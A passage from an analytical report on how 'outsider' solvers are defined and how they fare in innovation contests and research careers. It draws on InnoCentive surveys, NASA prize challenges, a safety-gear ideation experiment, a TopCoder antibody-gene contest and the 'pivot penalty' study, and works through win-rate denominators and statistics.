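| Home industry | The seeker's industry with the places a team has worked | The researcher, from interviews |
| Text distance | The words of the problem with the words of the solver's papers | Software |

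### What each measure picks up

A self-rating depends on how broadly people define their field. One polymer specialist may think of her field as chemistry and give a synthesis problem a 2, while a colleague with the same skills thinks of his as polymers and gives it a 6. Jeppesen and Lakhani worry about a related bias, that people in low-status fields may see a smaller distance than people in high-status ones. They argue that respondents could probably judge the distance accurately, because most had doctorates and had spent an average of about 43 hours on their entries. Such people surely understood the problem, but they may not all have used the scale in the same way.

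The interest match records only whether a solver had ticked the problem's discipline. About 47% of the survey respondents had, and they were about as likely to win as the others (a correlation of 0.006). The match didn't predict winning in the regressions either. So for the same people in the same contests, outsiders have a borderline advantage when distance is self-rated, but neither group has an advantage when it is measured by the interest match.

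One reason the two measures disagree is that people who select many interests are more likely to match a problem by luck. The number of interests had a correlation of 0.324 with having a match, but people with many interests also tended to rate problems as further from their field. A generalist could easily count as an insider when judged by matching interests and as an outsider when judged by their own rating.

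The industry a solver works in has little to do with scientific subject. An architect who designs a building for Mars is an outsider to the space industry, but much of the work is architecture.

Ihl and colleagues used text distance in their experiment on nanotechnology requests. It measures everyone the same way and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In a simple version, software represents each text as a mix of topics, and the distance between two texts is half the sum of the absolute differences in their topic shares. Suppose a request is 70% about coatings and 30% about optics, while a scientist's papers are 60% about coatings and 40% about batteries. The distance is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.4, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no topics in common).

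This measure can't place people who have never published, including many engineers in industry. It also depends on vocabulary. Rewording the greasy potato chip problem as one about delicate wafers covered in a viscous fluid probably moved it away from food science and towards semiconductor manufacturing, even though the physical problem was the same.

Imagine a chemist who wrote her doctoral thesis and several papers on polymers, has worked for a cosmetics company ever since, and enters a drug maker's contest for a slow-release coating. She rates the problem a 4, at the boundary of her field. The drug maker filed it under biochemistry, which she didn't tick as an interest, so she is an outsider by interest match, as she is by home industry. But she is an insider by text distance, because her old papers use many of the same words as the problem statement.

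### Changing the label on a problem

InnoCentive's staff and the seeker chose each problem's discipline from a list of up to 60 areas. They had to choose before anyone knew what the solution would look like, so the label reflects which field they expected it to come from.

Filing a problem under a different field can change whether outsiders or insiders have the higher win rate, even if the same people enter and win. The physicist described earlier used electromagnetism on what a firm had thought was a chemical engineering problem. In a hypothetical set of such contests, 80 chemists and 20 physicists enter, and two from each group win. If the seekers file the problems under chemistry, the physicists are the outsiders, and 10% of outsiders win, compared with 2.5% of insiders. If they file the same problems under physics, the two rates swap.

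Posted problems are probably mislabeled more often than problems in general. A firm that correctly identifies a problem as physics can ask a physicist, but one that mistakes it for chemistry may keep giving it to chemists, fail, and eventually post it as a chemistry problem. A physicist who then solves it is counted as an outsider, despite being a specialist in the right field.

The people who define a field's boundaries may have an interest in where those boundaries fall. *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA* (Lifshitz-Assaf, 2018) describes research professionals as known for keeping their work within clear boundaries and rejecting good ideas from outside them. If a laboratory's scientists define their field narrowly, more of the people who help them will count as outsiders.

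Self-ratings avoid some of this, because solvers can ignore the official label. But the wording of the problem statement can still affect their ratings. To a crystallographer, a problem described in terms of toxicology will seem further from their field than one described in terms of protein structure.

### Far from the problem, close to the solution

All four measures are meant to capture a solver's distance from the problem, but who wins may depend more on the solver's distance from the solution.

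Researchers often picture the search for a solution as a walk across a landscape in which each point is a possible approach and its height shows how well that approach works. *The Opportunists in Innovation Contests* (Vrolijk and Szajnfarber, 2022) describes good solvers as "close to the highest peak", a phrase from the management scholars Afuah and Tucci. These solvers don't have to search far because their usual methods already nearly solve the problem.

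One example is Scaled Composites, an aircraft design company that won the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE in 2004 for a reusable crewed vehicle that could make short flights into space. It was an outsider by industry because it had never worked on spaceflight, but it had spent years building experimental aircraft that outperformed existing ones.

The InnoCentive survey also suggests many solvers started close to a solution. Most said they already had at least some of the information they needed when they first saw the problem. On average, they rated their familiarity with similar problems at 4 out of 7, which the survey labelled "somewhat familiar". As we saw earlier, about 72% of winners and a similar share of losers built on existing solutions.

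None of this shows that being close to the solution made people win. Familiarity had almost no correlation with winning (−0.05), and someone who knows a lot about similar problems can still have the wrong method for this one.

It is also hard to measure distance from a solution fairly, because nobody knows what the solution is until someone finds it, and then the winner will always seem to have been close. To test the idea, researchers would have to ask all entrants before the contest starts which methods they regularly use. They could then compare the win rate of everyone who regularly used the successful method, including those who lost, with the win rate of the other entrants.

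### Three famous outsiders

The protein crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem with methods common in her own field is the clearest case of an outsider who already had the expertise a problem needed. According to Jeppesen and Lakhani, she would not normally have come across toxicology problems, and the firm had not expected an answer from crystallography. They write that she used "local" knowledge on a relatively distant problem. Another crystallographer might also have solved it, but a botanist, who is at least as far from toxicology, probably would not have.

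Whether John Harrison counts as an outsider depends on how one defines the longitude problem. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a navigator who knows the time at home and can find local noon from the sun can work out how far east or west the ship has sailed. The strictest standard in the 1714 act was half a degree, or two minutes of time. On a six-week voyage, a clock had to gain or lose less than three seconds a day to meet that standard.

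Put that way, longitude is a problem for a clockmaker. Most people at the time thought of it as astronomy, but Vrolijk describes how Harrison saw it as a matter of replacing a clock's pendulum with something that a ship's motion would disturb less. He was far from the problem as Newton understood it and well inside the problem as he restated it himself. (He wasn't a typical clockmaker either, since his design differed markedly from those of the leading makers.)

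Harrison was also an outsider to the establishment. Cass Business School describes the public contest as giving him an "entry port" to a debate that his position would otherwise have kept him out of. A clockmaker with powerful friends would not have been an outsider in this sense.

The third case is a NASA contest to predict dangerous solar storms. Vrolijk and Szajnfarber use the winner, a radio engineer, as an example of a distant solver because NASA treats solar storms as part of heliophysics, the study of the sun and its effects on the space around it. They write that he used expertise from his own field and that his solution far surpassed NASA's algorithms.

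His occupation alone doesn't show how far outside the field he was. A radio engineer could have never thought about the sun, but solar storms disrupt radio signals, so he had more reason than most people to know about them. Radio work also routinely involves finding patterns in noisy data. And he may have studied relevant physics before he became an engineer. If he had trained in the physics of charged gases, for example, he would be better described as a physicist with an engineering job.

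### What NASA's contests show

Most of what we know about solvers' distance from the solution comes from stories like these. Vrolijk and Szajnfarber, however, classified winners and losers by more than one kind of distance. They studied seven of NASA's Centennial Challenges, including the two on Mars habitats and carbon dioxide that Vrolijk followed closely. The others covered robots for Mars, small satellites and living human tissue. In all, 227 teams took part and 28 won a top prize.

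The researchers interviewed 60 of these teams, including 22 of the winners, and classified each one in three ways:

- **Distant or local.** Local teams had substantial ties to the space industry. All others were distant.
- **Neighbour or stranger.** Neighbours described earlier experience with the problem or the technology. Teams that said the subject was new to them, or didn't mention their experience, were strangers.
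- **Opportunist or transactor.** Opportunists entered as a step towards something longer-term, such as a business, a technology they wanted to develop or a place in the industry. Teams that planned to stop after the contest, or didn't mention any plans, were transactors.

The last column of this table is a rough estimate for all 227 teams, explained below.

| Class | Teams interviewed | Winners | Share who won | Estimated win rate among all teams |
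|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 30 | 12 | 40% | 14% |
| Local | 30 | 10 | 33% | 11% |
| Neighbour | 22 | 8 | 36% | 12% |
| Stranger | 38 | 14 | 37% | 12% |
| Opportunist | 32 | 15 | 47% | 18% |
| Transactor | 28 | 7 | 25% | 7% |

Distant teams won slightly more often than local ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.79). Neighbours and strangers won equally often. The largest gap is between opportunists and transactors, and even that has a p-value of about 0.11.

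Vrolijk and Szajnfarber conclude that a team's plans were the best predictor of winning, because 15 of the 22 winners were opportunists, while only 12 were distant and 8 were neighbours. These figures are shares of wins, so neighbours come last partly because only 22 of the 60 teams were neighbours. Opportunists did have a higher win rate than transactors, but predicting that opportunists win and transactors lose is right for 36 of the 60 teams, two fewer than predicting that every team loses.

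The shares of teams that won are also much too high. The researchers interviewed 79% of the winners but only 19% of the other teams, so 37% of the sample had won, compared with 12% of all teams. In the last column, each interviewed winner therefore counts as 28/22 (about 1.3) winners and each interviewed loser as 199/38 (about 5.2) losers. For distant teams, that gives about 15 winners and 94 losers, a win rate of 14%. This assumes that the interviewed winners were typical of all winners, and the interviewed losers of all losers.

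The 60 teams that Vrolijk and Szajnfarber studied may not be representative of all the entrants. They don't explain how they chose the teams, and the numbers in Vrolijk's dissertation show that coverage varied widely by contest. They included 13 of the 16 teams from a contest for robots that collect samples, but only 3 of the 92 from a contest on simulated robots. The simulation contest therefore accounts for two-fifths of all the teams but only one-twentieth of the interviews. It also had a single winner, while 7 of the 13 teams in the satellite contest won a top prize. Which contest a team entered may therefore have affected its chance of winning more than anything the researchers classified.

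The dissertation also contains an earlier version of the analysis, apparently of the same 60 teams. It counts 34 teams as distant instead of 30, so at least four teams were reclassified between versions. It also counts 18 first-prize winners instead of 22. Insiders did better in this version, with 9 of the 26 local teams winning (35%), compared with 9 of the 34 distant teams (26%). It isn't clear how much of the reversal comes from reclassifying teams and how much from counting winners differently.

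Another difficulty is that the neighbour class mixes familiarity with the problem and familiarity with the technology. One team in this class had been developing 3D-printed concrete houses on Earth before NASA asked for printed habitats on Mars. It knew the technology very well but may have known nothing about Mars. Its background in ordinary construction would make it an outsider by industry, although it was already working on much of the solution.

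Anywhere from none to eight of the 12 distant winners could have been like this. Vrolijk and Szajnfarber chose not to examine how their three classifications overlapped, because they wanted to know which one best predicted winners. A table combining the first two would have shown whether distant teams did well only when they already knew the technology, but it would have been very imprecise with 22 winners split four ways.

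A team's plans may result from winning as well as contribute to it. NASA has given contracts to winners of earlier contests, so a team that has just won, or expects to, has good reason to tell an interviewer that it wants a future in the industry. A losing team may decide it only ever wanted the prize. Vrolijk and Szajnfarber also caution that NASA's contests could attract more opportunists than others do, because NASA is known for working with winners, and that their result may not apply to simpler contests. InnoCentive's contests for written proposals would be an example.

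### An older argument about marginal scientists

Sociologists of science had the same trouble defining outsiders long before online contests. In 1960 Joseph Ben-David argued that inventions usually come from people outside the occupation the invention affects. Jeppesen and Lakhani cite his work on medicine alongside 1970s studies of molecular biology and protein crystallography. All of these studies found that the scientists behind major innovations tended to be marginal to the field.

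Crystallography also shows how quickly a field's boundaries can move. It was the subject of a 1973 study on how new specialties develop. The founders of a specialty almost have to come from other fields, because nobody can have trained in one that doesn't exist yet. About thirty years later, InnoCentive's crystallographer could solve a problem with methods that were routine in her field.

In 1983 Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh published an article on marginality and innovation in *Social Studies of Science*. Jeppesen and Lakhani take from it the term "focused naïveté", which means a useful ignorance of what everyone in a field assumes. They also cite it for the idea that a scientist may be marginal either because they work in a different technical field or for social reasons such as age, employer or where they studied.

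The next year, the same journal printed short responses from Roger Handberg and Dean Keith Simonton, and a reply from Gieryn and Hirsh. Simonton asked in his title whether the marginal effect was "all that marginal". Jeppesen and Lakhani describe the exchange as part of a debate about how to measure marginality and how much it matters for solving scientific problems. They cite Handberg when introducing their own measure, the distance that solvers themselves perceive.

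Whether an innovator counts as marginal depends on the measure, and with enough measures to choose from, almost every innovator is marginal in some way. A 28-year-old physicist who moves into biology at a famous university is marginal by age and training but central by employer. If she makes a discovery, a writer who believes marginality helps people innovate can point to her physics degree, and one who doesn't can point to her university.

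The same freedom can mislead a careful statistician. Suppose a researcher tests five independent measures of marginality at the usual 5% level, and none has a real connection with innovation. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Jeppesen and Lakhani note that studies of age, employer and degrees had produced mixed results, which is roughly what we would expect if the effects were small or the measures captured different things.

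### Which meaning of "outsider"?

People still use "outsider" in several senses. The literature review in *Adapting to LLMs* (2025), a study of insiders and outsiders in science, groups together scientists with little standing in their field, people free of its conventions, and companies not tied to existing customers. A new company with no old factories to protect may well take more risks than an established one, but that doesn't show how well a biologist will do on a chemistry problem.

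Works in Progress classifies people by occupation when it lists a clockmaker, a draper and the musician who discovered Uranus as outsiders, in contrast to experts and specialists. The musician, William Herschel, was already a very skilled observer who was building his own telescopes and systematically surveying the sky when he found the planet.

Different claims about outsiders need different definitions:

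| Claim | What "outsider" has to mean | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms should show their problems to other fields | Someone from a field the seeker didn't have in mind | Training and work, against a discipline fixed before the contest |
| Methods from one field can solve problems in another | Someone far from the problem who already has a relevant method | Distance from the problem, and the methods each entrant uses |
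| Fresh eyes see what experts miss | Someone new to both the problem and the methods that might solve it | Familiarity with each, before the result |
| Industries overlook ideas from elsewhere | Someone who has not worked in the industry | Employment history |
| Talented people without status deserve a hearing | Someone without the usual degrees, posts or connections | Qualifications and affiliations |

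The InnoCentive survey is most relevant to the first claim, but it relied on self-ratings, and the average winner's rating of about 3.3 placed the problem inside their own field. The crystallographer is a good example of the second claim. The survey gives little support to the claim about fresh eyes, since its main result compares people who were equally familiar with similar problems.

NASA's distant teams fit the claim about industries and did about as well as local ones. Harrison is a better example of someone without status than the typical InnoCentive solver, who had a doctorate. A physicist with a doctorate who wins a chemistry contest is not an amateur, even though her field may be far from chemistry.

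## Do other studies find that outsiders do better?

In most other studies, whether outsiders do better depends on how success is measured. Their ideas tend to be more novel but are often less useful. A second survey on InnoCentive found no overall link between winning and how far a solver's expertise was from the problem's field. Scientists who move away from their own earlier work usually have less impact.

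### A second survey on InnoCentive

In *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, Acar and van den Ende (2016) surveyed people on the same platform that Jeppesen and Lakhani had studied, using the same seven-point question about distance. They emailed 3,005 people who had entered scientific contests between December 2009 and May 2012, and 646 gave usable answers. They then kept only the contests that already had a winner, which left 230 respondents, 218 of them in the main regression.

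This survey was better than the first in that everyone answered about their most recent entry, whether or not it had won. In the first, past winners answered about their most recent *winning* entry. But keeping only contests with a winner leaves out every attempt at a problem nobody solved, and as we saw earlier, those missing failures can change which group seems to do better.

In Acar and van den Ende's study, distance alone had no detectable effect on winning. The odds ratio for distance was 0.99, apparently for each point on the scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.29. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

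Effort predicted winning, with an odds ratio of 3.45 (p = 0.013). The researchers measured effort as the logarithm of the hours people had worked. If they used base 10, someone who worked ten times as long had about three and a half times the odds of winning. In the first survey, hours also predicted winning better than distance from the field did. In both surveys, people who felt further from the field had less experience of similar problems, with a correlation of −0.41 in the first and −0.40 in the second.

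### Do the two surveys contradict each other?

The second survey doesn't really contradict the first, because it was too small to rule out a modest effect. In the working paper on the first survey, the odds of winning were multiplied by about 1.5 for each standard deviation of distance, or 1.25 for each point. The second survey's interval, 0.76 to 1.29 per point, includes that estimate. Over the full six steps of the scale, the interval means outsiders could have anywhere from a fifth of insiders' odds (0.76⁶ ≈ 0.19) to 4.6 times their odds (1.29⁶ ≈ 4.6).

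A rough calculation can combine the two surveys. In the first, winners and losers differed by about 0.49 points, and dividing that by the variance of the ratings (1.794²) gives an approximate rise in the log odds of 0.152 per point, with a standard error of about 0.096. In the second, the logarithm of 0.99 is −0.010, and the width of the interval implies a standard error of 0.135. Each result then counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error:

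combined = (0.152 ÷ 0.096² − 0.010 ÷ 0.135²) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.096² + 1 ÷ 0.135²) ≈ 0.10

That is an odds ratio of about 1.10 per point, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.29. Starting from the working paper's regression instead gives 1.14, which isn't significant either. The two surveys adjust for different things, so these figures are only approximate. The best guess is still that distance helps entrants a little, but the evidence is weaker than before the second survey.

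### Who benefits from searching widely?

Acar and van den Ende gave most of their attention to a different result. They had also asked people how many areas of knowledge they had drawn on, from a single domain to a wide variety. The effect of distance seemed to depend on both this and effort:

| | Drew on few domains | Drew on many domains |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | Outsiders more likely to win | Insiders more likely to win |
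| Low effort | Little difference | Little difference |

This is a three-way interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the combination of two others. It could explain why distance had no effect overall, since a positive effect in one group and a negative effect in another can cancel out. The bottom row is less informative, because people who made little effort rarely won, wherever they came from.

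The proposed explanation is reasonable. Insiders tend to get stuck on the first familiar idea they have, and looking at other fields helps them escape it. Outsiders already have a different starting point, but they need to concentrate to understand the problem well enough to use that starting point.

The main reason for doubt is the small number of winners. The article's main text doesn't give it, but the standard error allows an estimate. In a regression of this kind, the standard error is roughly

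1 ÷ (*s* × √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)))

where *s* is the standard deviation of the distance ratings, *n* the number of people and *p* the share who won. If the ratings were as spread out as in the first survey (1.8 points), then *p* is about 8.5%, which is 18 or 19 winners. Overlap between the predictors would make the true number somewhat higher, perhaps 20 or so. The full model has eight predictors, and a common rule of thumb asks for at least ten winners for each. With so few winners spread over the four cells of the table, a handful of different results could have changed the pattern.

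The p-value for the interaction was 0.008. If Acar and van den Ende chose this hypothesis before looking at the data, that is fairly strong evidence for it. But three factors can produce seven effects (three single, three two-way and one three-way). If none of them were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.008 or lower would be 1 − 0.992⁷, or about 5%.

The meaning of "few domains" is also unclear for an outsider. The protein crystallographer who solved the toxicology problem might have said she used one domain, crystallography. Another outsider who spent weeks reading only toxicology might also have reported one domain. The first would have transferred a method and the second would have learned a new field, but the survey question doesn't distinguish between these cases.

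The interviews that accompanied the survey give some evidence on the earlier question of whether judges prefer unfamiliar ideas. Acar and van den Ende spoke to seven InnoCentive employees who passed messages between companies and solvers, including written feedback on why entries had won or lost. The employees described novelty as a main criterion, alongside whether the company could use the idea. They weren't the judges, but if they were right, outsiders with fresh ideas should have had some advantage, and the survey found no sign of one overall.

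The Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, presented the study under the headline *The Creative Power of 'Outsiders'*, although it also passed on the advice to insiders. The results would have supported a headline about the creative power of insiders nearly as well. Pacific Standard's *How to Win a Science Contest* changed the denominator, saying the odds were based on all the contests each person had won, when each respondent actually contributed one entry that had either won or lost.

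### What happens when everyone has to try?

Both surveys cover only people who chose to enter. Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, avoided this with an experiment in which nobody could choose their problem. They recruited 71 carpenters, 71 roofers and 71 inline skaters. All three groups have safety gear that people don't wear because it is uncomfortable. Carpenters' masks make them sweat, roofers' belts dig into the skin, and skaters' kneepads restrict movement.

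Each person suggested improvements to all three products, in random order, during a telephone interview. This made everyone an insider for one product and an outsider for the other two, so differences in talent between people could not explain the result. Experts in each market then rated the 639 ideas without knowing whose they were.

After adjustment for differences between participants, outsiders' ideas were 0.19 standard deviations more novel than insiders' and 0.22 standard deviations less useful. Both differences were statistically significant but small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen outsider's idea would be more novel than a randomly chosen insider's about 55% of the time, and less useful about 56% of the time.

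The gap in novelty was larger among the best ideas. It was only 0.03 at the 25th percentile, but 0.41 at the 85th and 0.34 at the 95th. We would expect this pattern if outsiders' ideas vary more, which the InnoCentive data couldn't show. Insiders' advantage in usefulness was largest around the median (0.41) and much smaller at the 95th percentile (0.07, not significant).

That may be promising for a contest that pays only for the best entry, but a firm wants ideas that are both novel and useful. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.20, so the most novel ideas were not necessarily the most useful. Franke and colleagues don't report how many ideas from each group rated highly on both.

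The experiment doesn't remove every kind of selection. Of the 1,030 people on the original list, 306 took part, and those who agreed to discuss safety gear on the phone may have been unusually interested in it. More importantly, the researchers chose three markets that they already knew shared a problem. A roofer asked about kneepads, for example, knows what it is like to wear uncomfortable protective equipment. Outsiders without such relevant experience, such as florists, might have done worse.

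People also had only up to five minutes for each problem, and used about two on average. With more time, insiders might get past the obvious ideas, and outsiders might learn enough to make a novel idea practical. Ideas from more distant markets were even more novel, but this comparison depends heavily on the skaters, who were younger than the craftsmen and may simply have been more creative.

Franke and colleagues also estimate how much the effect they found could be worth to a company. At the manufacturer 3M, projects that consulted "lead users" (people whose needs are ahead of the market) from other fields had forecast sales of $146 million, compared with $18 million for traditional projects. They attribute part of that difference to the choice of market, which gives an estimate of more than $40 million per project. They rightly warn against taking the figure literally, because it applies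 results from two-minute phone answers to years of product development.

Drawing on distant ideas doesn't always lead to more novelty either. *Inspiration Source Distance and Design Ideation* (2014) examines a web platform where people built on one another's design ideas, and reports that conceptually closer sources were associated with more creative results across different design problems. But it concerns the distance between a problem and the ideas people drew on, not between the problem and the people themselves, so it doesn't directly contradict the experiment.

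### Programmers and an antibody problem

A programming contest about antibody genes is probably the best documented success by people without training in a problem's field. The body makes each antibody gene by joining segments from a larger set, with random changes along the way. Researchers who read these genes need software to work out which segments each one came from. For *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (2013), Lakhani, Boudreau, Loh and colleagues gave this task to TopCoder programmers for two weeks, with $6,000 in prizes.

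The organisers first removed the biology from the problem. Programmers saw a problem about 100,000 strings of letters, each made by joining three shorter strings from known sets A, B and C, with some letters added, deleted or changed. They also prepared test data and a scoring rule that rewarded accuracy and speed.

None of the entrants was a computational biologist, and only five said they worked in research and development or the life sciences. Yet 30 of them wrote code that was more accurate than a method based on MegaBLAST, a widely used tool from the US National Institutes of Health. That method got 72% of the segments right. Sixteen also beat idAb, a program that one of the researchers had written specifically for this task, which got 77% right. Eight reached 80%, close to the highest score possible. The three fastest entries processed a million sequences in 16 seconds, compared with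 about 47 minutes for idAb and more than four hours for MegaBLAST.

This was a real improvement, and the automatic scoring left no room for judges' tastes. But how impressive the success rate is depends on the denominator:

| Compared with | Entries that were more accurate | Share of the 122 who submitted | Share of the 733 who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaBLAST | 30 | 25% | 4% |
| idAb | 16 | 13% | 2% |

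On accuracy, idAb would have come 17th in a field of 123. If the typical entrant had been as good as idAb's author, about half of the 122 entrants would have beaten it. This comparison is a little unfair to the entrants, since some may have given up accuracy for speed. Most entries were less accurate than the specialist's program, but the contest worked because it produced many attempts and provided a way to find the best of them.

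The contest also had no group of insiders to compare with. To find out whether outsiders do better, the organisers would have needed a group of computational biologists given the same two weeks, scoring rule and prizes. Comparing the best of 122 new programs with one or two existing ones can't separate the advantage of being an outsider from the advantage of having 122 tries.

It is also doubtful that these programmers were far outside the problem, though they were outsiders to immunology. Once the biology was removed, the task was to match strings of letters quickly, which is ordinary work for a competitive programmer. Three computer scientists who reviewed the code found ten basic techniques, and entries that combined more of them tended to score higher. MegaBLAST used four of the ten and idAb used three. The people who translated the immunology problem into a programming task had to understand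 both fields.

According to the journal's disclosure, one of the paper's authors was an employee of TopCoder, the contest platform, and another was a paid consultant to it. These ties matter less than they might elsewhere, because anyone can download the prize-winning code and test it. A later paper, *Advancing Computational Biology and Bioinformatics Research Through Open Innovation Competitions* (2019), describes three more competitions that produced better methods than the established ones. It presents them as highlights, so we can't use them to estimate how often such contests succeed.

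Lakhani's summary, in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard researchers experiment with open innovation*, is that someone outside a problem's field can often come up with a good solution. The antibody contest supports that claim well, and the claim can be true even if outsiders do no better than people in the field.

### Scientists who change direction

Research careers provide much larger samples than contests. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues studied how scientists and inventors fare when they move away from their earlier work. The study covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, according to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*, a news summary of the journal's editorial on the study. The further people moved, the less impact their new work had. This held across fields,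 career stages and levels of productivity, and the penalty has grown over time.

For papers, they measured distance by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with those its author cited before. The distance is 0 if the two lists match and 1 if they have nothing in common. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion, but it can count a change of journals as a change of subject. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous public review of the working paper, questions the use of journals instead of fields. It also suggests that changes in journals' preferences or the timing of rewards could explain part of the result. For example, a scientist's first paper in a new field might do badly while the fifth does very well.

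The denominator includes only published papers and granted patents, so projects that failed completely are missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 scientists stay in their field and 100 move. The stayers publish 80 papers, 8 of them highly cited, and the movers publish 40, 3 of them highly cited. The share of papers that are highly cited is 7.5% for movers and 10% for stayers, but the gap is wider when counted per scientist, with 3 highly cited papers per 100 movers and 8 per 100 stayers. If failed moves are more likely to go unpublished than failed projects in a scientist's own field, the real penalty for moving is larger than the measured one.

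Other biases work in the opposite direction. Researchers tend to cite people they know, so a newcomer's paper may get fewer citations than an equally good one by an established author. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a paper solved a problem.

People who change field choose to do so, just as people choose to enter contests, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the comparison. Some move because they have a very good idea for the new field, which should make movers look better than a typical outsider. Others move because their old field has run out of money or interesting questions. Hill and colleagues partly address this by studying unexpected events, such as the Covid-19 pandemic, that pushed researchers out of their areas or pulled them into new ones. Larger moves were still associated with lower impact, so poor timing by people who chose to move is unlikely to be the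 whole explanation.

Arts and Fleming (2018), in *Paradise of Novelty—Or Loss of Human Capital?*, studied inventors who enter new fields. They expected a new field to expose inventors to knowledge they could combine in new ways, but also to leave them without their usual expertise. Inventors' patents in new fields tended to be more novel but less valuable, similar to the result for the carpenters, roofers and skaters. These data also leave out inventors who tried a new field and never obtained a patent.

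*Nature*'s editorial treats the penalty as something to fix, because science needs people who are willing to explore. That may be right even if most moves turn out badly for the researchers, since a few could be valuable enough to make up for the rest. But this is a reason to support people who change field despite their lower success rate, and it would make little sense if outsiders generally did better.

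### Why the results differ

| Study | Denominator | Outcome | Result for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeppesen and Lakhani | 320 entrants who answered a survey | Winning | Slightly better, borderline |
| Acar and van den Ende | 218 surveyed entrants, in contests with a winner | Winning | No detectable difference |
| Franke and colleagues | 639 ideas from 213 people | Novelty | Better |
| Franke and colleagues | The same 639 ideas | Usefulness | Worse |
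| Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues | 122 programmers who submitted code | Accuracy against existing tools | Best entries better, most worse |
| Hill and colleagues | Published papers and granted patents | Impact | Worse |
| Arts and Fleming | Granted patents | Novelty | Better |
| Arts and Fleming | Granted patents | Value | Worse |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Outsiders did better on novelty in both studies that measured it for people working outside their field, but worse on usefulness, value and impact. A winning entry usually has to be both new and useful, so the two effects may largely cancel out. Based on the figures from the safety gear experiment, a judge who weighted novelty and usefulness equally would prefer insiders' ideas by a trivial margin, and would prefer outsiders' ideas if novelty counted for more than about 54% of the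 score (0.22 ÷ (0.19 + 0.22)). Such offsetting effects would fit the small or undetectable differences in the InnoCentive surveys, and also NASA's contests, where distant and local teams won about equally often.

The difference between the best entry and the average one explains the antibody contest, but not the pivot penalty. Hill and colleagues mainly measured impact by whether a paper was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Outsiders did not do well on that measure, although they could have done so even if most of their papers were weak and only a few were brilliant.

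A more likely reason is that changing fields requires much more than entering a contest does. Scientists who move have to find a good question, learn what others have already tried, and persuade specialists to take their work seriously. In a contest, the seeker has already chosen the question and promised to read the answers, so an outsider only has to supply the method. So a physicist who would struggle to build a career in chemistry might still be worth asking about a particular chemistry problem.

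## What is a fair denominator for an outsider success rate?

The question of whether to ask a physicist about a chemistry problem needs a different denominator from the question of whether physicists are better at chemistry. The most common mistake is to answer either question with outsiders' share of wins. Suppose 80 of the 100 people who enter a contest are outsiders, as are 6 of the 10 winners. Outsiders won most of the prizes, but only 7.5% of outsiders won one (6 of 80), compared with 20% of insiders (4 of 20).

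Works in Progress reviewed about 200 winners of five prizes in computing and neuroscience, and found 18 whose prize citations connect AI with brain science. Fourteen of the 18, or 78%, had at least partly interdisciplinary training. This share of wins is good evidence that interdisciplinary people did most of the prize-winning work connecting the two fields. It doesn't show that they were more likely to succeed, because nobody counted the people who tried to connect the fields and won nothing. Someone trained in both fields is also arguably an insider to work that connects them.

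### Where would the comparison reverse?

A count of winners can still be useful without its denominator, because we can try a range of values for the missing number. The relation between shares and rates from the start of this report gives:

ratio of win rates = (interdisciplinary winners ÷ other winners) ÷ (interdisciplinary people who tried ÷ others who tried)

The first part is 14 ÷ 4, or 3.5. As a rough starting point for the second part, Works in Progress reports that 55% of researchers in the 1960s had less than half of their papers in a single field, falling to under 40% in the 2010s. These figures cover all of science and are based on researchers' papers, not their training. People who tried to connect AI with brain science were surely more interdisciplinary than that, so the range has to extend well above 55%.

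| Interdisciplinary share of those who tried | Their win rate ÷ everyone else's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.3 | 1.6 to 22 |
| 55% | 2.9 | 0.9 to 12 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 78% | 1.0 | 0.3 to 4.2 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.6 |

A group has a higher success rate than everyone else when its share of the wins is larger than its share of the people who tried. Interdisciplinary people had 78% of the wins here, so they did better than others if they made up less than 78% of the people who tried, and worse if they made up more.

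The last column allows for the small number of winners. If each winner independently has a probability *p* of being interdisciplinary, the lower limit for *p* is the value at which 14 or more out of 18 would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(18, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁸⁻ᵏ = 0.025, adding up *k* = 14 to 18

Here C(18, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 18. The solution, 52%, is the lower limit. The upper limit, at which 14 *or fewer* would occur 2.5% of the time, is 94%. The reversal point could therefore be anywhere from 52% to 94%, and the advantage is distinguishable from chance only at the top of the table.

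Small counts make win rates uncertain even when the denominator is known. In the contest with 10 winners, the 95% interval for the win rate is 3% to 16% for outsiders and 6% to 44% for insiders. Insiders won nearly three times as often, yet Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.11.

If researchers can't count everyone who tried, they can at least compare winners with similar people who didn't win. *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) matched more than 23,000 prizewinners with non-winners who had similar records. Such a comparison could show whether interdisciplinary training is more common among winners. But it would miss any advantage that had already given interdisciplinary people better records, since the matching removes differences in records.

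### Which denominator fits which question?

| Question | What to divide by | What the InnoCentive data lack |
|---|---|---|
| Should a firm post this problem? | Comparable posted problems, solved or not | Results of other research on similar problems |
| Should this outsider try? | People with similar information who tried | People who started work and gave up |
| Are outsiders better than insiders? | Both groups' attempts on the same problems, with the effort they took | Distance for most entrants, and for everyone who looked and did not enter |
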